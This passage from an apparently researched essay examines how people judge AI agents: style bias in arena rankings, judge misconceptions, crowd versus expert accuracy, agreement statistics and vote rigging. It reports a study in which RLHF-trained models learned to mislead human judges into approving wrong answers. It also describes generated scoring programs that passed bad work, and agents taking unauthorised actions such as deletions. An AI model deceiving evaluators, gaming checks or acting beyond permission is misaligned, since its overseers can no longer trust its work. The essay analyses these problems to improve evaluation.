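Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting the rankings makes them a better measure of ability. They compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for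 everything. Good models may write longer and better-organised answers because they include more information, in which case the adjustment removes part of what makes the answers good.

RSI Arena's second round suggests that judges there favored longer answers partly because those answers were better. The agents received the first round's votes on their own models and could train them further. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 61 tokens to 508. Even after adjustment for length and formatting, its gap to Nvidia's own version of the model shrank from 207 points to 35, so its answers probably improved in other ways too.

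After style adjustment, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra was level with Nvidia's version in both rounds. Yet in a short extra round, people preferred Nvidia's version in 39 of 65 comparisons and the other in only 18. Someone choosing which model to offer users should look at the raw result, because users will see the answers with their style included. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who can change the style separately. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right as long as the researcher chooses the style features before seeing how they change the order.

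### Confident tone, flattery and the researcher's wishes

A confident tone may sway a judge who can't check the facts. Surge AI describes an Arena user who voted for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI says the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. But this is one example, votes are recorded without reasons, and Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in criticising public voting. A better test would be to show judges the same claims in confident and hesitant wording.

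Evidence about flattery is also indirect. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after users complained that it was too flattering and agreeable (Storyboard18, 2025). The complaints show that some people dislike flattery when they notice it, but not how they would vote in a blind comparison. Flattery can't affect votes on the navigation videos, but a coding agent can praise the user's idea in its final message. Hiding that message from half the judges would show whether it affects votes.

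Judges may also try to help the researcher. In Westwood's experiment, an AI system could usually work out the purpose of a political science study, but this doesn't show how often people work it out or whether they act on it. In *AAAWorld*, there was a related effect, as players who had given earlier feedback on a game accounted for part of its apparent improvement. If judges favour whichever agent they think is the researchers' own, the result will look like an ordinary preference. It helps to give the agents neutral names and to recruit judges who had no part in developing them.

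### Ideas about how machines behave

When asked which video looks human, judges compare each one with their own idea of how a machine behaves. Some expect a machine to be clumsy and others expect it to be perfect, so two judges can notice the same smooth movement and give opposite answers.

Milani and colleagues found signs of this in the judges' written reasons when they compared judges who picked the human in more than 80% of pairs with the rest. Both groups mentioned smoothness about equally often, but the accurate judges more often described smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often called it a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate judges expected AI to move better than a person.

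The comparison is partly circular, because a judge who expects machines to move smoothly will score badly whenever the agent is the jerkier of the two. The groups also watched different videos. Some of the judges who gave reasons had seen the hybrid agent and others the new, smoother one, and most judges of the new agent were in the less accurate group. Milani and colleagues did not find that the reasons differed by agent, so this is less of a concern.

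Judges' familiarity with action games, or with this particular game, didn't predict their accuracy for any of the three agents. The researchers suspect this is because almost everyone knows what walking and running look like. Recruiting keen players probably wouldn't have solved the problem, at least for a task this simple.

#### When judges can tell but reverse the labels

Webster and Amos's crowd study shows how strongly a shared belief can affect the results. They showed 384 students six pairs of 30-second clips and asked which crowd in each pair was real. The real movements came from a university building in Edinburgh, and a standard model of pedestrian movement produced the others. Guessing would give three right answers on average, but the students averaged 1.6.

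Guessing would also put about 3% of students, or 12 people, at either zero or six correct, but 154 students (40%) had one of those scores. Fourteen got all six right and 140 got all six wrong. Those 140 sorted the clips as consistently as the 14 but reversed the labels. Many students took the real crowd's sudden changes of direction as a sign that it was fake.

Some of those sudden changes may have come from the camera system rather than the people. Its tracking errors made figures flick briefly between two directions, and Webster and Amos added similar flicks to the simulated crowd, matching the amount by eye. An imperfect match could have given students a clue unrelated to how crowds behave. All the students also watched the same six pairs in class, so the result may not apply to other clips. Still, the result shows that judges with low accuracy can be able to tell two things apart.

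Reversed labels can also cancel out correct ones and bring average accuracy to 50%, as can judges reading the question in two different ways. Even an equivalence test on the average would then pass an agent that everyone can distinguish from a person. The spread of the judges' scores reveals the problem. Most judges who guess on six pairs get two, three or four right, whereas in an even mix of perfect and fully reversed judges, everyone scores zero or six.

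The new navigation agent looks better by this check. The middle half of its judges scored between two and four out of six, the same range that guessing would produce. A large group of judges with reversed labels would have widened that range, but a smaller group could still be present.

Researchers can also avoid relying on the labels by showing judges three clips, two from people and one from an agent, and asking which is the odd one out. A judge who thinks machines move smoothly and one who thinks they move jerkily would both choose the agent. Showing labelled examples beforehand would also correct the reversal, but the study would then measure whether people can learn to recognise the agent. A game designer who wants a character to convince ordinary players needs to know what those players believe without training.

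### How sure judges feel

Judges' certainty can depend on how much they have seen and how easily an explanation comes to mind, but neither makes their judgments correct. In the study by Milani and colleagues, judges were most certain about the hybrid agent, with a median uncertainty of 1.92 on the five-point scale compared with 2.17 for the symbolic agent, but they were no more accurate about it. They were as certain about the new agent as about the symbolic one, although they were right about the new agent far less often.

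The hybrid agent's longer clips may explain the extra certainty. These are comparisons between groups, so they don't show whether an individual judge is more accurate when certain. A researcher could test this by comparing the accuracy of certain and uncertain answers on pairs with a known answer.

Without that check, giving more weight to confident votes could make a result worse. Suppose 40% of judges feel certain but choose wrongly because they mistakenly believe that machines move smoothly, while the other 60% choose correctly but feel unsure. Counting each certain vote twice would turn a 60% majority for the right answer into a 57% majority for the wrong one.

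## Whether judges can tell good agent work from bad

If a game designer wants a character to look human, the character succeeds when viewers take it for a person, whatever an expert thinks. But a data analysis can be wrong even if everybody likes it. Judges can also be wrong about whether code works or whether an agent did something its user had not allowed.

Many tasks involve both opinion and fact. Viewers can tell whether a teaching video holds their attention, but not always whether its facts are right. In BASALT, how good a house looks is a matter of opinion, while whether the agent damaged the village is a matter of fact. A single vote on which agent did better combines the two, so the win rate doesn't show how much weight judges gave to each.

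### Where an ordinary viewer is good enough

Crowd workers seem to do well when the question is about taste. *PrefGen* (2025) describes a system that generates images to suit a user's preferences. Fifty people on Prolific made 900 comparisons and preferred the same method as a panel of experts, but by wider margins, choosing it at least 88% of the time against every rival. The paper suggests that crowd workers go by first impressions such as colour and style, which makes them more like ordinary users. That is a fair reason to use them to judge images, but the method won so easily that the comparison is not a hard test of whether crowds and experts agree.

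Gaming experience didn't predict accuracy in the navigation study, which Milani and colleagues explain by saying that movement is familiar to everyone. They expect experience to matter in the full game, where players also fight and compete for objectives, and they can't rule out a small effect even for navigation. In all three experiments, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points with each step up the scale of familiarity with action games, but the groups of 50 to 92 judges were too small to distinguish this from chance.

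### Why agent work is hard to check

An agent's work can be long and technical, and it can contain errors where nobody looks. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* has examples of such work. Three engineers with at least three years' experience compared two AI systems that write plans and programs for testing other agents. The instructions allowed 15 to 20 minutes for understanding the agent and 20 to 30 more for each system's plan and program. The engineers needed 68 minutes per case.

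One of the two systems wrote a program to score travel itineraries. The program searched for any of 30 action verbs, so a remark that the museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. For another agent, the same system wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for expert review on a five-point scale, but the program only looked for keywords. A judge who skimmed the plan, or checked only that the program ran, would have missed these flaws.

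The engineers preferred the other system in 79.5% of their judgments and the keyword-counting one in 10%, and called the rest ties. Yet the preferred system's programs ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt in only 26 of 40 cases, against 12 of 40 for its rival. These figures are for the stronger of the two language models the researchers tried. Part of the preference also came from the scoring guide, which favoured short code in few files, as the preferred system was instructed to write.

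The records of agents that talk to customers are less technical but still long. The engineers and researchers who judged conversations for Chang and colleagues each compared 75 pairs. In the telecom tasks, a typical conversation had 48 messages and ten uses of software tools. Even at five minutes a pair, each judge would need more than six hours, plus time to read the company's policy.

When few judges find an error, the worse output can win. Suppose one of two reports contains a serious mistake but looks more professional. Judges who find the mistake choose the other report, and judges who miss it prefer the flawed one 65% of the time. The flawed report then wins the vote unless more than about 23% of judges find the mistake.

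### Comparing crowds with experts and known answers

The best-known experiment on convincing errors comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and compared answers from before and after training with human feedback. Training made people approve of more answers without making the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems. Some wrong programs passed tests that the judges had written themselves.

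The models were small by today's standards, so those figures are a poor guide to current agents. But the cause remains, because training on people's approval still rewards whatever wins it, including mistakes that people rarely notice.

Crowds can also differ from experts when nobody has trained a model to please the crowd. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed a 2021 dataset of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at no more than 0.07 on any of the four qualities.

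The crowd's ratings would have been useless for ranking the systems. Differences between the systems explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, roughly what chance would produce, compared with between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

It is unclear what the crowd workers were agreeing about. Narayanan finds that neither summary length nor a tendency to rate all four qualities on one overall impression explains their agreement. Attaching the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries would produce much the same pattern, so that error is worth ruling out. The result also doesn't prove the experts right. They saw one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more.

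Newer work on summaries also found a gap between crowd workers and experts. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested 787 people from Prolific on 20 documents whose summaries an expert had already rated. To qualify, a person's ratings had to correlate at least 0.65 with the expert's on each of four qualities. Only 167 (21%) passed. The other 79% may still have been able to judge a summary, because failing on one quality was enough to exclude someone and a single expert set the standard for each type of document.

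Crowds do better with short factual claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that people's typical truthfulness ratings for public statements rose clearly with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Checking one statement is much less work than checking everything an agent did. Schmidtová and colleagues had workers check claims against long hotel descriptions, and many of the errors the workers marked were not errors.

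The teaching-video contest in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* is closer to ordinary agent work. People from Prolific compared videos from ten systems, and a panel of teachers, school principals and professors then ranked the top three systems on new lessons. Both groups put the same system first. Their agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ranking of the three would put that system first a third of the time.

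Factual accuracy seems to have had little influence on the crowd's votes. Judges wrote reasons for 145 comparisons, most often mentioning visuals (34%), coverage of the topic (30%) and examples (26%). Accuracy was not among the ten most common reasons. An AI judge found a serious factual error in about one video in six across the whole contest. The ten systems the crowd judged had high accuracy scores, though, so their videos may have had few errors to notice.

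### Why agreement doesn't show that judges are right

Studies often report Krippendorff's alpha as evidence of good judging. It compares how often judges disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything less gives a negative value. In this example, three judges each make the same four comparisons:

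| Comparison | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Pairs of judges who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | left | left | right | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | right | right | right | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | left | right | right | 2 of 3 |

The judges disagree in 4 of the 12 pairings, so the observed disagreement is 0.33. Six of the 12 answers are "left" and six are "right". If you draw one answer at random, 6 of the remaining 11 differ from it, so the expected disagreement is 6/11, or 0.55. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39.

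Chang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.35, which comes from similar figures. Two judges of the same pair agreed 67.6% of the time on average. If answers split evenly between left and right, judges would agree 50% of the time by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.324/0.5, or about 0.35. All three judges agreed on 77 of the 150 pairs. Alpha also depended on who was on the panel, at 0.45 for one group of three and 0.24 for the other.

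A majority vote could still be fairly accurate despite these low numbers. If the judges were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 67.6% agreement would mean that each was right about 80% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 89% of the time. But the same agreement would also result if each judge were right only 20% of the time. Alpha doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't use the correct answers. It would still be 0.39 if you swapped every "left" and "right" in the table.

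Judges often make the same mistakes because they skip the same pages or trust the same signs of quality. Schmidtová and colleagues found that workers given longer hotel descriptions raised more false alarms than workers given shorter ones. Yet two sets of workers with the longer descriptions agreed slightly more on which passages to mark. Their overlap was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for two sets with the shorter descriptions, where 1 is perfect overlap. The difference is small, but higher agreement didn't identify the more accurate group.

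When most answers favor one side, alpha and similar measures can be low even if judges usually agree. The engineers in the 68-minute study agreed 96.7% of the time on which system met the user's requirements and 95.0% of the time on whose program followed its plan. Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.94 for the first question and 0.70 for the second. Answers to the second question must have been much more one-sided, so chance would have produced most of the agreement. Reporting the raw percentage beside the corrected figure avoids this confusion.

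Removing people who disagree also raises alpha. Liu and colleagues sent reminders to the people judging summaries when alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded anyone whose correlation with the others fell below 0.60. After the exclusions, alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84, but other readers might agree much less.

### Whose opinion the result represents

Judges chosen for accuracy are less representative of the public. The 167 people who passed the summary test had at least an undergraduate education, so they may not share the public's taste in summaries. An engineer may know better than a customer whether an agent followed the company's policy, but the customer is the better judge of whether it was friendly.

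Experts' judgments can also reflect the teaching traditions they know. The panel in the teaching contest came mainly from Taiwan's education system, but the videos were in English and followed an American curriculum. The organisers warn that the rankings reflect Taiwanese teaching traditions. American students might have preferred a different system.

In a public arena, nobody chooses the voters, and whoever votes most has the most influence. A programmer who votes every day can outweigh dozens of accountants who each judge one spreadsheet.

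#### Rigged votes

Some voters may also want a particular model to win. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest new votes could raise a model's rank. An attacker can help a model even in comparisons where it doesn't appear, by voting against its close rivals, because those votes lower the rivals' Bradley-Terry ratings.

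Rigging an agent arena is slower, because each vote usually requires two complete runs. But agent arenas also have far fewer votes. DSArena's 2,038 votes on 12 models come to about 340 per model. In an arena of that size, 30 planted votes for an average model would raise its win rate from 50% to 54%.

#### Choosing which version to publish

A company could gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena without casting a vote, by testing private versions of its models and withdrawing those that did badly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reports that Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena disputed parts of the study, and several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

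The statistical problem doesn't depend on who is right about the details. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing it without collecting new votes would make luck look like improvement. A fair procedure is to use the private tests to choose a version, then rate that version again using only new votes. Researchers who try several versions of their own agent before the main study should do the same.

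### Ways to help judges check

#### Use experts where knowledge is the problem

Expertise helps when laypeople would miss an error even with time to look, but experts still have just as much to read in a long trajectory. The technically trained panelists in Chang and colleagues' study often disagreed, so it makes sense to give experts gold questions too, rather than assume their job title makes them accurate.

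#### Give judges tools

Judges can often check facts they could not find on their own. They can run a program, open the source behind a claim, or look at a list of every file the agent changed. To spot unauthorised actions, a judge could compare each purchase, message or deletion with what the user allowed.

A tool helps only if judges use it. Schmidtová and colleagues encouraged their workers to search the hotel descriptions with Ctrl+F, but this didn't prevent the false alarms. Tools that suggest a verdict have a different risk, because people tend to adopt an AI's suggestions. A list of changed files seems safer than an AI summary saying the changes were fine.

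#### Ask smaller questions

Asking judges to rate each quality separately can distinguish good writing from good content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, judges rated summaries by people higher than those by all five AI models for information and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They rated two of the models higher than people for coherence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured AI summaries because they asked only for an overall preference, which can depend mostly on fluency. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own judges also gave an overall ranking, and human summaries beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The choice of judges, or having them consider each quality as well as the ranking, may explain the difference.

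*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found a clearer split between ratings of individual notes and overall preference. People rated a human's and an AI's notes on sentences that might offend disabled people. Sentence by sentence, the two did about equally well. The human's notes scored slightly higher for finding the problem in six of seven surveys, and the AI's scored slightly higher for correcting it in six of seven. But when people were asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human. The paper suggests that the AI's notes were better formatted or easier to follow as a whole. If so, the overall vote reflected a real difference in presentation, but it isn't evidence that the AI found more problems.

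Someone still has to weight the smaller answers to pick an overall winner. In the 68-minute study, the researchers gave 30% of the total to whether a program measured relevant things and 15% to whether it met the user's requirements. Another team could reasonably reverse those weights. Even with fixed weights, the engineers disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 cases, although they agreed on 97% of individual judgments. It seems best to publish the separate results so readers can see whether the winner depends on the weights.

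#### Run automatic tests beside the vote

A test can check the same fact in every run, but it may not distinguish the agents. The customer-service tasks came with a program that checked, among other things, whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records. Chang and colleagues ran it on 329 pairs in which one agent had instructions to solve the customer's problem better. That agent scored higher in 49 pairs and lower in nine, and the two agents tied in 271. In the banking tasks, the average score was only 0.04 out of 1. When nearly every attempt fails, people may still be able to tell which one came closer to succeeding.

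Tests can also pass bad work. In the 68-minute study, some generated programs handled errors so broadly that they never crashed, but gave every agent a score of zero. Others ran on made-up data instead of the agent's real behaviour. The researchers therefore counted a program as successful only if its results were meaningful.

Using a test or an AI judge as a first filter saves money, but it can remove good agents before anyone sees them. In the teaching contest, an AI judge reduced 77 teams to ten, the crowd reduced those to three, and experts chose the winner. The AI judge ranked the eventual runner-up ninth, so a cut at eight would have eliminated that team. The AI judge also ranked the crowd's eighth and tenth choices first and second. Organisers could measure how often a filter makes such mistakes by also sending a few randomly chosen rejected systems to the human judges.

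Arena now also scores agent sessions on whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unauthorised actions. These scores should accompany a preference score because a satisfied user may not know what the agent did along the way. Unauthorised actions may be too rare to appear in a study of a few dozen videos. If an agent deletes something without permission in 1% of its runs and judges see 60 runs, there is a 55% chance that none of them includes such a deletion. Automatic checks on thousands of runs can find these cases, and people can then decide whether the user had given permission.
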